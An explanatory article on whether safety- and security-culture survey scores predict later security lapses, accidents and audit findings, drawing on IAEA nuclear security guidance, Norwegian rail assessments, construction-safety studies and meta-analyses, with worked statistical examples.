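# Do safety-culture survey scores predict security performance in high-consequence organisations?

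## What culture surveys measure and why they might predict security

A culture survey is a questionnaire in which staff rate statements about their organisation, and an analyst averages the ratings into a score for a team or site. Nuclear operators, oil companies, air forces and hospitals run these surveys because their failures can kill people, and because serious accidents are too rare to serve as an ongoing measure of performance. Older surveys ask about safety, meaning protection against accidents. Newer ones ask about security, meaning protection against people who intend harm, such as thieves, saboteurs, spies or employees who open files without authorisation. Boards, auditors and regulators may take a high score as a sign that a site is well protected. That is reasonable only if the score is related to what happens afterwards, and most of the research on this concerns safety.

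### Where the idea came from

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a study of 20 Israeli factories that used a 40-item questionnaire to ask workers how much safe conduct mattered in their company. He called what it measured safety climate. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit him with the first formal definition, "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment" ("molar" meaning overall rather than detail by detail). Companies with a better climate tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective, though these judgements were opinions rather than accident counts.

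The phrase "safety culture" came instead from accident inquiries. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, recount that US investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant blamed management more than hardware. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase for this kind of explanation. It spread before it was clearly defined. The foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) acknowledges that the meaning was open to interpretation and that guidance on assessment was lacking. The report defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

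The concept of security culture came later, through diplomacy. In 2000, experts discussing a revision of the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material included it in a list of fundamental principles. States agreed to add those principles to the treaty in 2005, and the amendment took effect in 2016. The IAEA's 2008 guide *Nuclear Security Culture* defines the term as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviour that support and enhance nuclear security. This definition closely follows the one for safety culture but adds behaviour, which matters when testing predictions. If "culture" includes good behaviour, then a finding that culture goes with good behaviour is partly true by definition.

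The IAEA's first specific guidance on assessing security culture, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, came later still, in 2017, after organisations had tried out drafts of the method. *Security Culture and its Self-Assessment as Supplementary Tools for Nuclear Security Training* (Khripunov, Kutchesfahani and Khairul, 2016) lists trials in Indonesia, Bulgaria and Malaysia. The earliest, in 2012–2013, surveyed 624 of the 1,035 employees at three Indonesian research reactors, roughly three decades after Zohar's survey.

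### Culture, climate and the score

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs, values and habits that determine how much priority an organisation gives to safety. Security culture is the equivalent for protection against deliberate harm. Edgar Schein, whose model of organisational culture is probably the one nuclear researchers use most, describes culture as basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and now teaches newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. People seldom put such assumptions into words, which makes them hard to ask about in a questionnaire.

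Safety climate is closer to the surface than safety culture. Beus et al. (2019) define it as employees' shared perceptions of how important workplace safety is and what priority it gets. These perceptions can change with a new manager or a bad month, so a climate score describes an organisation only at the time of the survey. Most questionnaires measure climate, including many with "culture" in the title.

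The score is a further step removed, since it depends on which statements the designers chose. Kines et al. (2011) found that safety climate questionnaires are generally inconsistent in their items and in how they label groups of items, so two "climate scores" may not measure the same thing. Questionnaires also vary in length. Morrow and colleagues used 60 statements at US nuclear plants, while Hahn and Murphy (2008), in *A short scale for measuring safety climate*, validated six on hospital and nuclear-energy samples. Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, later gave the same six to Italian construction workers.

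| Statement that staff rate | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" | Morrow and colleagues | Safety: the organisation's priorities |
| "Workers and management work together to ensure the safest possible conditions" | Mazzetti and colleagues | Safety: cooperation on site |
| "Members of my team show trust in and acceptance of security procedures" | IAEA (2017 guide) | Security: colleagues' attitudes |

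Another statement in the IAEA guide is about whether respondents themselves promptly report discrepancies in how people carry out security procedures. It covers their own conduct rather than their perception of the organisation, and an employee who breaks the rules has the most reason to answer untruthfully. The guide also recommends using only positive statements, so somebody who ticks "agree" for every statement will report a strong culture whether or not one exists.

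The IAEA's suggested scale runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The assessment team averages the answers to each statement and colours the result red below 4, yellow from 4 to 5 and green above 5. Most organisations may well score in the green. In the safety survey by Morrow and colleagues, which also used a 7-point scale, the average across 63 nuclear sites was 5.61. If nearly all sites score in the green, the colours barely distinguish them, but differences between their scores could still help predict security performance.

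Those differences are real but modest. The definition of climate requires that colleagues share their perceptions, and Morrow and colleagues found that people at the same site answered more alike than people at different sites. Their published test statistic implies that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites.

The calculation uses the reported F-ratio of 3.71 and the average of 46 respondents per site. The rest of the variation was disagreement among people at the same site.

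The IAEA guide warns assessors against drawing premature conclusions even from a mostly positive survey, because surveys record the visible signs of a culture and may miss its deeper layers. It recommends adding interviews, document reviews and observation. According to the guide, the main purpose of its indicators is to stimulate thought and learning. It does not promise that boards can use the score as a forecast.

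### The chain that a prediction assumes

For a score to say anything about later failures, a sequence of causes has to hold:

what the organisation rewards → what staff perceive → what they intend → what they do → how often something goes wrong

The survey measures the second item and the prediction concerns the last. The research behind the sequence comes mostly from safety.

Staff learn from daily experience which behaviour their employer expects, rewards and supports. Mazzetti and colleagues argue that if managers praise output and tolerate shortcuts, employees conclude that safety comes second and act accordingly. But most employees experience the organisation through a supervisor. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that the organisation's climate affected safety behaviour entirely through the work group's climate, and that groups within a single organisation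 differed meaningfully because supervisors used their discretion differently. An accurate site average can therefore be badly wrong for a particular group, such as the night shift.

Perception does not always lead to intention either, since an employee may correctly see that management cares about security and still regard it as the guards' job. Khripunov and colleagues think it safe to assume that most nuclear staff take ownership of safety, but they say attitudes to security range from ownership to mere compliance, apathy and avoidance. They argue that some staff are unlikely to contribute to security, however good the procedures are, unless they believe a credible threat exists.

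Then people have to do what they intend. Time pressure, forgetfulness and ignorance of the procedure can stop them, and this gap between intention and action is one of the better-documented breaks in the chain. Mazzetti and colleagues tested the middle of the sequence on 278 construction workers, who filled in questionnaires before and after a 16-hour safety course. Workers who reported a better climate beforehand also reported higher risk perception and more safety knowledge and, through these, safer behaviour afterwards. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that climate scores can forecast behaviour, because the workers described their own behaviour immediately after the course ended.

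Finally, most careless acts cause no harm. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each unsafe act opens a hole in one layer of defence, and an accident happens when holes in several layers line up. Chance plays a large part in whether they do. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which safety behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but safety climate did not. Neal and Griffin attributed this to climate being an earlier link than behaviour in the chain of causes leading to an accident.

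### What changes when someone intends harm

Much carries over from safety to security. Propping open a secure door is a similar habit to leaving off a helmet, and the IAEA's 2008 guide bases both cultures on a questioning attitude, prudence and good communication. The chain should work about as well for security as for safety when the problem is carelessness, but this reasoning doesn't cover deliberate acts.

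Security differs from safety in that an adversary can adapt. A thief can wait for the shift with the laxest supervisor and try another door after the operator fixes the first, whereas a pipe corrodes at the same rate whoever is on duty. The weakest team may therefore matter more than the average, but a site score is an average. A clean record is also harder to interpret, because ten years without a theft may mean that protection was good or that nobody tried.

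Secrecy makes both survey scores and incident records less reliable. The IAEA's 2008 guide describes safety culture as one in which everyone shares information openly, while security culture restricts communication to authorised people with a need to know. Many employees therefore cannot judge how well security works, even though they are surveyed about it. Confidentiality also makes self-assessment likely, according to the 2017 guide, so fewer outsiders check the result. Incident counts depend on people noticing and reporting lapses. Someone who copies a file may leave no trace that anybody looks for, and a vigilant site may log more lapses than a negligent one.

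The third difference is that the respondents may include insiders, people with authorised access who cause harm through carelessness, under pressure or on purpose. IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021) presents security culture as a tool against insiders as well as outsiders, which is plausible if alert colleagues notice odd behaviour. However, one person's answers barely change the score. In a sample of 46, one respondent switching from 1 to 7 on a statement moves the average by 0.13 points. A would-be thief would therefore barely affect the average by answering honestly, and would raise it slightly by lying.

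### Correlation and shared variance

Researchers usually express the relation between scores and outcomes as a correlation, written r. It runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together along a straight line. At 0 there is no such relation. If better scores go with fewer failures, r is negative. Here are five invented sites, with a survey score from one year and a count of security lapses from the next:

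| Site | Survey score | Lapses the following year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 5.2 | 3 |
| C | 5.4 | 6 |
| D | 5.6 | 2 |
| E | 5.8 | 4 |

The average score is 5.4 and the average number of lapses is 4. Multiplying each site's difference from the average score by its difference from the average number of lapses, then adding up the results, gives -0.6. The squared differences add up to 0.4 for scores and 10 for lapses. Those two sums multiply to 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. Dividing -0.6 by 2 gives an r of -0.3.

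The square of r is the shared variance, here 0.09 or 9%. Guessing 4 lapses for every site, without using the survey, gives squared errors that add up to 10. Predicting lapses from the best straight line through the scores reduces that total to 9.1. The 9% is a share of the variation between sites, not the share of lapses that a better culture would prevent. A correlation of this size also doesn't rank sites reliably. Site E has the best score but only an average record, while site B has a poor score and the second-best record. With five sites, an r of -0.3 could easily be due to chance.

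If each step between perception and outcome depends only on the step before it, the correlations multiply, so three steps with correlations of 0.6 give an overall correlation of about 0.22, which accounts for under 5% of the variance in outcomes. Before looking at their nuclear safety data, Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in absolute value, which would account for 4% to 9% of the variance.

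Predictive validity is the degree to which a score is related to an outcome recorded later. Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff between June and August 2010 and compared the scores with plant records for 2010 and 2011. Because almost half of 2010 had passed when the survey opened, the 2010 comparison cannot show whether poor culture caused problems or problems made people answer more negatively. The 2011 comparison is nearer to a forecast, but it does not establish a cause either, because an ageing, underfunded plant might produce both low scores and later failures. An auditor could still use the scores to decide where to look first, but a manager would need evidence of causation before expecting higher scores to improve security.

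*Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* argues that a climate factor in a safety survey should count as key only if it predicts actual safety performance. Applying the same standard to security means collecting survey scores from several sites or teams, then checking whether those with better scores go on to have fewer security failures. The later record would cover lapses, audit failures, access violations (use of a system, file or area without permission) and the results of live tests.

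## Choosing a survey score and a security record to compare

Anyone who tests a culture score against a security record has to decide which survey statements to use, whose answers to average and which record to treat as security performance. A bad decision can hide a real relation or produce a false one. The main assessment method described below comes from nuclear security, but nearly all the figures on how surveys and records mislead come from safety research on railways, building sites and hospitals.

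### What to ask, and whom

A survey statement can be about the respondent's own attitude ("Security matters to me"), the respondent's own conduct ("I always lock my screen") or what happens nearby ("People here hold the door for someone without a badge"). Statements about what happens nearby suit a team score best. Colleagues who watch the same door are describing the same thing, so it makes sense to check whether they agree, whereas their private attitudes can differ without anyone being wrong. The IAEA guide advises teams to reword some of its indicators to deal strictly with individual attitudes. The reworded statements may help a manager plan training, but they are probably a weaker measure of the team.

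Staff can report only on practices they see, and the IAEA lists asking them about things they know nothing about as a pitfall of surveys. Its survey form has a "not applicable" box for such statements, and it asks anyone who ticks "neither agree nor disagree" to write down why. An analyst should leave the "not applicable" answers out of the average and publish how many there were. If half the staff at a site can't judge whether visitors have escorts, for example, the score for that statement is based only on the other half's answers.

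The wording of a survey statement can affect its ratings as much as its subject does. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes two safety assessments that the consultancy DNV made of Norway's national rail administration, in 2010 and 2011. In the first, managers rated statements about safety management on a five-point scale. The statements that contained the word "safety" received significantly higher ratings, and ratings of the others varied much more. When the consultants asked managers about this, a typical answer was that the word set off "organisational reflexes" and that people thought harder when it was missing. A security survey could well have the same problem. People are likely to give the approved answer to "Security is a priority here", but to answer "Visitors sometimes walk around alone" from recent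 memory.

If respondents' tendency to give the approved answer adds half a point at every site, the correlation between scores and later lapses stays the same, because correlation depends on differences between sites. The score becomes a worse predictor when some sites inflate their scores more than others, for instance because a manager's bonus depends on the result. A score that predicted lapses while nobody cared about it may stop doing so once the board sets a target for it.

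The mix of respondents also has to be similar at each site. The IAEA guide treats security staff and everyone else as two subcultures. If one site surveys mostly guards and another mostly engineers, their scores will differ even if the sites are identical. Contractors and night-shift workers are easy to leave out, and they may have the most access with the least supervision.

Non-response can also distort a survey average. The error equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap between respondents' average score and the average the others would have given. In the Norwegian assessments, 74% and then nearly 80% of staff responded. For *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) posted a survey to 614 union members in the north-western United States and got 135 back, or 22%. If non-respondents would have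 scored their employer one point lower, the average would be 0.2 points too high at an 80% response rate and 0.78 too high at 22%. On the IAEA's colour scale, the larger error would turn a true 4.5 (yellow) into green. Nobody knows the real gap, but an analyst can look for signs of one by checking whether people who answered only after a reminder gave lower ratings.

Anonymity encourages frankness but limits what an analyst can test. The IAEA considers voluntary participation and confidential answers essential. Answers can be confidential and still carry a code that links them to a name. Without that code, as in an anonymous survey, an analyst can compare answers with access logs only team by team. Matching individuals requires a trusted outsider to hold the codes, and staff who know about the codes may answer more guardedly. Even without a code, job title and shift may identify someone in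 a team of four.

Anonymity doesn't stop people from giving the approved answer either. The word "safety" raised the ratings even though neither DNV nor the rail administration could identify respondents. Some of this effect seems to come from habit or sincere belief rather than fear.

### The IAEA's six stages

The IAEA's 2017 guide, number 28-T in its Nuclear Security Series, makes the survey one part of a longer self-assessment:

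1. Senior managers announce the assessment, explain how they will use the results and appoint a team from different departments. An independent expert may help with the first few rounds.
2. The team and senior managers draw up a plan that fits the available time, budget and tolerance for disruption.
3. The team collects data. One suggested order is a survey followed by interviews, with document review and observation going on at the same time.
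4. The team analyses the results, compares the conclusions from each method and rechecks any that conflict.
5. The team sorts its findings into red, yellow and green.
6. The team reports to managers, shares the main points with staff and helps to write an action plan.

The colours in the fifth stage summarise everything the team has learned, so a theme's colour can differ from its survey colour once the other evidence is in. The guide warns that a precise figure for how far an organisation meets the reference levels could be misleading.

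A survey reaches many people cheaply and gives a baseline for later years, but the results don't show why people answered as they did. The guide gives an example in which many respondents agree that security is "a clearly recognized value in the organization" and many others disagree. The assessment team suspects a divide between security staff and the rest, slow adaptation by new employees, poor communication, or senior people failing to set an example (for instance, senior staff and important visitors may be skipping tiresome access checks). Further interviews and discussion rule out the first two explanations and leave the last two. An average of the survey answers would have been middling and would have shown neither the disagreement nor its causes.

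The Norwegian assessments give a real example from safety. In both years employees rated their organisation's reporting of incidents quite highly, but Rolfsen and colleagues held more than 200 interviews, of about 70 minutes each, that contradicted the questionnaire. Staff reported technical faults and incidents involving outside organisations, but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues, because they feared sanctions and thought it disloyal. Most staff could therefore honestly answer yes to "Do people report incidents here?" while leaving out the incidents that matter most. Rolfsen concludes that nobody should study safety culture with questionnaires alone. Rolfsen worked for the firm that sold the assessment, including the interviews, but the contradiction is specific enough to take seriously.

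Documents show what managers intended to happen, and comparing them with interviews and survey answers can reveal where practice has drifted. However, managers may refuse access to classified files. Observers look at what people do during shift changes, drills and meetings, but people commonly behave differently when watched. The IAEA guide says that observations recorded earlier are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment. Without trust, interviewees will choose what to mention.

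All this probably gives managers a better picture of their organisation, but it makes predictions harder to test. The documents in the review include security event reports and records of non-compliance. If a team marks a site red partly because it had ten breaches last year, a correlation between red ratings and last year's breaches is circular. Even the survey may not be independent of the record, since the guide suggests using past incidents to choose which parts of the culture to examine.

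Researchers can save the survey averages before anyone opens the incident files, and compare them only with the following year's record. They should separately test the overall rating against a simple forecast that next year's breaches will equal last year's. If the rating predicts no better than that, the interviews and questionnaires have added nothing to the forecast, though they may still help managers decide what to fix.

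### When individual answers can become a team score

Software will average any set of numbers. Whether the average describes a team depends on how far its members agree and on whether teams differ from one another. Suppose two teams of five rate the same statement on a 7-point scale:

| Team | Individual answers | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 5 | 4 |

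The variance here is the sum of squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of people. Both teams score 5, which fairly describes what people in team A think but matches the view of only one person in team B.

A common index of within-group agreement compares the observed variance with the variance expected from random answers. If all seven answers were equally likely, the variance would be 4. The index is 1 minus the observed variance divided by 4, so team A gets 1 - 0.5/4 = 0.875 and team B gets 1 - 4/4 = 0. By convention, researchers often accept 0.70 as enough agreement to justify an average. The index overstates agreement in most teams, because people tend to choose answers in the upper half of the scale whether or not they share a view of their own team.

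Prediction requires differences between teams as well as agreement within them. If every team in the company agrees on a score of 5, the averages describe the teams well but can't predict which will have more lapses. The intraclass correlation (ICC) therefore compares differences between teams with differences within them. A and B have the same mean, so an ICC calculated for those two teams alone offers no support for using the score to tell them apart.

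Now add a team C, whose members answered 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 0.5. The calculation needs two quantities:

- **Within teams:** the average of the three variances, (0.5 + 4 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.67.
- **Between teams:** the squared differences between the team means and the overall mean of 4.33, added up, multiplied by the five people in each team and divided by one less than the number of teams. This gives 6.67.

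ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual answers comes from which team people belong to:

ICC(1) = (6.67 - 1.67) / (6.67 + 4 × 1.67) = 0.375

The 4 is the team size minus one. About 37% of the variation lies between teams, and the rest is disagreement among colleagues. ICC(2) estimates how reliable the team averages are:

ICC(2) = (6.67 - 1.67) / 6.67 = 0.75

An ICC(2) of 0.75 is respectable, but it describes the set of teams as a whole, and team B's answers are still evenly split between low and high. An analyst therefore has to check agreement within each team as well. If team B's low answers came from guards and its high ones from engineers, the two groups need separate scores. If the split doesn't match any visible grouping, it is better to report the spread alongside the score of 5 than to report the score alone.

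Averages become more reliable as more people contribute because individual quirks cancel out, so a score can be usable even when colleagues disagree a lot. In the US nuclear safety survey by Morrow and colleagues, only about 6% of the variation lay between sites. With an average of 46 respondents per site, that figure implies that the reliability of the site averages, or ICC(2), was about 0.73. With five respondents per site, it would fall to about 0.23. If a company surveys whole sites and then ranks five-person teams, the ranking may reflect little more than noise.

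Noise in the scores also weakens any correlation with later events. As a rule of thumb, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. A true correlation of -0.30 between scores and lapses would appear as about -0.26 when the reliability is 0.73, and as -0.14 when it is 0.23. Errors in the record of lapses would weaken the observed correlation further. A weak correlation among small teams may therefore mean that the scores were too noisy for a real relation to show.

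### Which security record to use

No single measure captures security performance. Staff reports, audits, access logs and live tests each record different failures, and different people can influence each source.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Lapses that somebody noticed and chose to report | Anything unnoticed or concealed | Staff, then whoever decides what counts as an incident |
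| Audit findings | Missing procedures, neglected equipment and broken rules found during a visit | Behaviour between visits and anything outside the auditor's scope | The auditor, though the site may influence dates and documents |
| Access-log violations | Blocked attempts, and entries that break a rule the system can check | Permitted access for a forbidden purpose, borrowed badges and systems without logs | The staff who set the permissions and alert rules |
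| Live test: simulated phishing | Who clicks on a harmless imitation of a malicious email, and who reports it | Lapses that don't involve email, and attacks better than the imitation | The team that writes and sends the emails |
| Live test: tailgating | Whether staff let a tester follow them through a controlled door | Untested doors and shifts | The tester, and anyone who warns colleagues |
| Live test: clean-desk check | Papers, badges and unlocked screens that people leave out | Material that people copy or take home | The inspector, and anyone who knows the date |

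In a live test, unlike in the other records, the tester knows how many chances to fail there were. If 200 people receive a fake email and 20 click, the failure rate is 10%, whereas ten reported incidents could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand. But the rate means little unless every team gets an equally convincing email, and it falls when the first recipient warns the office. Live tests also measure ordinary carelessness, so they can miss someone who plans to steal files and follows the rules to avoid attention.

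Access logs are attractive for comparison with a survey because they don't depend on people admitting to violations. However, they record who opened a file and usually not why. Using access for a purpose that isn't permitted is a violation, but its log entry may look exactly like normal work. The count also depends on the rules. If the security team tightens permissions in March, violations may jump in April without any change in behaviour.

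Audit findings involve more judgement. An auditor who has already seen a poor culture score may search harder and find more, which would make the score seem to predict better than it does. The simplest protection is to withhold the scores until the audit is finished. It is also better to have one auditor cover several sites than to use a different auditor at each, since some auditors report things that others let pass.

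The security record has to match the survey score in organisational level and time. A team's score should be compared with that team's own record, which can be hard to separate out when teams share a door or an account. Counts also have to be adjusted for team size and for opportunities to break the rules. Six violations in a team of 60 are a lower rate than four in a team of 20, and a team that opens restricted files all day has more opportunities than one that opens them twice a year. The survey should come first, and the analyst should choose the record and the period before seeing either result, because a correlation selected after trying six records is weak evidence.

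Common-method bias is a strong reason to take the security record from somewhere other than the survey. This bias can arise when the same questionnaire asks staff to rate the culture and to say how often they break security rules. Somebody in a good mood, or anxious to please, will rate the culture highly and admit to few lapses, so the two answers will correlate even if neither is accurate.

### Why a better culture can produce more incident reports

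The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that somebody reported. A better culture should reduce the number of incidents and raise the share reported, so the recorded total could rise or fall. Scores from a survey that works perfectly might therefore correlate positively with recorded incidents, even though a negative correlation would usually count as success for the survey.

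The best illustration comes from construction safety. In *Organizational under-reporting of injury rates* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti studied 37 companies at the building site of a large semiconductor factory, with about 2,400 workers. Each company kept the injury log that US federal rules require, and an insurance programme run by the factory's owner provided a second count. According to Moore and colleagues, the researchers compared the two counts and related the shortfall in each company's log to its safety climate. Companies with a poor climate failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, against 47% at companies with a positive climate, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey of Korean semiconductor workers.

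Those percentages can reverse a comparison. If two companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the one with the positive climate would report 53. A regulator who looked only at the logs would think the second company was nearly three times as dangerous. The second company would have to cut its actual injuries to about 36, a reduction of 64%, to report as few as the first.

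The study covers one building site and can't establish that climate caused the difference. The insurance count is also incomplete, because it can't include injuries that workers never mentioned to anyone. Washington State University's research page *accident under reporting and safety climate* distinguishes between workers not telling their employer about an injury and employers not telling the regulator. Comparing logs with insurance records mainly addresses underreporting by employers.

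Other safety studies look at whether workers report accidents, where the role of climate is less clear. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, studied 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. Supervisors' enforcement of safety was a more consistent predictor of employees failing to report accidents than the organisation's safety climate was.

*Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. These extremes measure different things, since the 20% were apprentice carpenters who had not told management about an injury, while the 91% were nursing-home workers with back pain who had not filed a compensation claim. The review also leaves it unclear whether a better safety climate raises or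 lowers reporting. In a study of patient-care workers, a better score for safety practices was associated with more reporting of injuries from needles and other sharp objects. But in a survey of veterans' hospital staff, which the reviewers rated as low quality, management's priority for worker safety appears among the barriers to reporting.

Severity makes a clearer difference. In one Michigan study in the same review, 68% of workers with physician-identified work-related pain did not file for compensation. Among those who missed more than seven days of work in a row, the figure was 27%. A record limited to serious events will therefore usually be more complete, but it will leave out most of the data because serious events are rare.

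The reasons people give for not reporting injuries suggest that security lapses could be at least as badly reported. In the survey by Moore and colleagues, 36 construction workers admitted to not reporting an injury. Of these, 72% had thought it too small to report and 25% feared that contractors would not hire them again. Pain and medical bills give an injured worker reasons to report, but someone who sent a confidential file to the wrong address may gain nothing from saying so. There is also no insurer's count of security lapses to compare with the organisation's own.

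Fear can also make a survey that predicts nothing appear to work. Staff at the Norwegian rail administration rated reporting highly but kept their own mistakes to themselves. If fearful staff do the same at some of a company's sites while staff at other sites report candidly, the fearful sites will have high scores and few reported incidents. Scores and reported incidents will then be negatively correlated, as the theory predicts, but only because staff concealed incidents.

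Live tests can partly solve this problem. Suppose two equally large teams each receive 50 fake malicious emails, and team D reports 30 while team E reports 10. Over the same year, D also reports 12 real malicious emails and E reports 6. If each team reports real emails at the same rate as fake ones, D received about 20 real ones (12 divided by 0.6) and E about 30 (6 divided by 0.2). D therefore probably faced fewer attacks than E, even though it reported twice as many.

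This correction works only for external threats, which people can report without embarrassment. The Norwegian interviews suggest that staff who readily report such threats may still hide their own errors. For those errors, tailgating tests, clean-desk checks and access logs are more reliable records to compare with a survey score. The number of incident reports is more useful as a measure of how willing people are to speak up.

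## How scores compare with accidents and inspection findings

Safety researchers have compared culture survey scores with injuries, inspection findings and staff behaviour at hundreds of workplaces. Better scores usually go with fewer accidents, but the relation is weak, with a typical correlation of about -0.24 between a team's or site's score and its later injuries. All the studies in this section are about safety and none measured security separately, so they are only an indirect guide to what a security score can predict.

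### What the meta-analyses found

A single study of safety climate may cover only ten or twenty sites, too few to distinguish a weak correlation from chance. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many such studies, giving larger studies more weight. Analysts usually then correct the average for measurement error by estimating how strong the correlation would be if the questionnaire were perfectly reliable. The corrected figure is useful for testing theory, but the slightly weaker uncorrected figure better reflects what a regulator can predict from actual scores, which contain error.

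Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis compared safety climate scores with accidents before and after the survey. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of factors associated with safe behaviour and accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) focused on injuries and whether they occurred before or after the survey. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) assembled 120 samples covering 81,213 people.

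| Meta-analysis | Whose score | Compared with | Samples | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individual | Safety behaviour | 31 | 0.49 |
| Christian and colleagues | Team or organisation | Safety behaviour | 10 | 0.51 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individual | Safety behaviour | 86 | 0.49 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individual | Accidents and injuries | 47 | -0.14 |
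| Jiang and colleagues | Individual | Errors, near misses and similar events | 22 | -0.17 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individual | Injuries before the survey | 32 | -0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Team or organisation | Injuries before the survey | 10 | -0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Team or organisation | Injuries after the survey | 11 | -0.24 |
| Clarke | Mixed | Accidents before the survey | 25 | -0.22 |
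| Clarke | Mixed | Accidents after the survey | 6 | -0.35 |

Morrow and colleagues also quote a figure of -0.39 from Christian and colleagues for the relationship between organisational climate and accidents. It comes from only six studies and doesn't separate earlier accidents from later ones. The meta-analyses draw partly on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

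A board usually has an average score for a team or site and wants to know what will happen next. The most relevant figure is therefore the correlation of -0.24 with later injuries that Beus and colleagues found across 448 teams or sites. The uncorrected average correlation is -0.22, or about 5% of the variance, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from -0.37 to -0.07.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average correlation. Beus and colleagues also estimated how much the true correlation varies between settings, and their range was -0.65 to 0.18. In some workplaces, better scores may go with no fewer injuries, or even slightly more, so an organisation can't assume the average applies to its own survey.

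Some parts of a questionnaire seem to predict better than others. Scores for managers' commitment to safety had a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries, with an estimated range of -0.41 to -0.18 across settings. Scores for safety procedures and for safety communication each had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that higher scores went with more injuries, but each result came from only four samples and could easily be due to chance. A short questionnaire should probably keep its statements about managers.

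Tailoring the statements to an industry doesn't clearly help. Jiang and colleagues found that industry-specific questionnaires correlated more strongly with safety behaviour than general ones did (0.53 against 0.47), but much less strongly with errors, near misses and similar events (-0.09 against -0.32). The difference for accidents and injuries was not statistically significant once they allowed for the industry's risk level and the timing of the measurements. They call these results tentative because their analysis included a limited number of studies. The comparison was also rough, since they counted a questionnaire as industry-specific if it contained any reference to the setting.

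### Why correlations with self-reported behaviour are larger

A correlation of 0.49 with behaviour corresponds to 24% of the variance, and one of -0.14 with accidents to 2%. Common-method bias probably explains part of this gap, because in most of the studies that Christian and colleagues list, the same employees rated the climate and described their own behaviour, usually at the same time.

A modest bias of this kind can greatly inflate a correlation. Suppose the true correlation between climate and behaviour is 0.20, but 30% of the variation in each set of answers comes from the same tendency to answer favourably. That tendency adds 0.30 to the correlation between the answers. The true correlation applies only to the other 70% of the variation, so it adds 0.14 (0.70 × 0.20). The survey would show a correlation of 0.44, more than twice the true one.

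Nobody knows the true share for most surveys, but researchers can avoid the problem by getting the two measures from different people. In one listed study, Cooper and Phillips surveyed 540 packaging workers about climate and had outside observers rate behaviour. Most studies do not use separate sources. Many of the accident figures are also self-reported, so even the weaker correlations with accidents are not free of the bias.

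Accidents would be harder to predict than behaviour even without any bias, because luck plays a larger part in them. In a hypothetical group of teams that average half an accident a year, the underlying risk might vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.25 accidents. If accidents occur at random around each team's risk, the yearly counts will have a standard deviation of 0.75, three times that of the underlying risk. A score that correlates at -0.60 with the underlying risk would then correlate at only -0.20 with the yearly count.

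Correlations with accidents can therefore understate how closely a score is related to risk, and correlations with self-reported behaviour can overstate it. The two can differ widely. Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge had a correlation of 0.61 with safety behaviour but -0.11 with accidents, and the correlation with accidents was not statistically significant.

The same caution applies to security surveys. If a supplier quotes a correlation of 0.5 between its survey scores and employees' own accounts of how well they follow the rules, a buyer should expect a much weaker correlation with access logs or the results of live tests.

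### Do low scores precede injuries or follow them?

Injuries can lower climate scores. Workers who see a colleague break an arm on an unguarded machine may conclude that their employer gives safety a low priority, and give lower ratings in the next survey. Beus and colleagues pointed out that many studies had compared climate scores with injuries from the preceding months or years. Researchers had usually presented the results as evidence that climate affects injuries, but Beus and colleagues treated them as evidence that injuries affect climate.

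The analysis excluded studies in which the survey and the injuries could have overlapped in time, then looked separately at injuries before the survey and injuries after it. For teams and organisations, the score correlated slightly more strongly with past injuries (-0.29) than with future ones (-0.24). The paper calls the difference "very small", and the confidence intervals overlap widely. For managers' commitment to safety, the correlation was stronger with future injuries (-0.30) than with past ones (-0.22).

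The other meta-analyses differ on whether scores correlate more strongly with accidents before or after the survey. Clarke found a stronger correlation with later accidents (-0.35) than with earlier ones (-0.22), although Beus and colleagues give the first figure as -0.33. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations about 0.13 closer to zero for later accidents than for earlier ones. That gap is as large as the average uncorrected correlation in their data, so an individual's climate rating may barely predict that person's future accidents.

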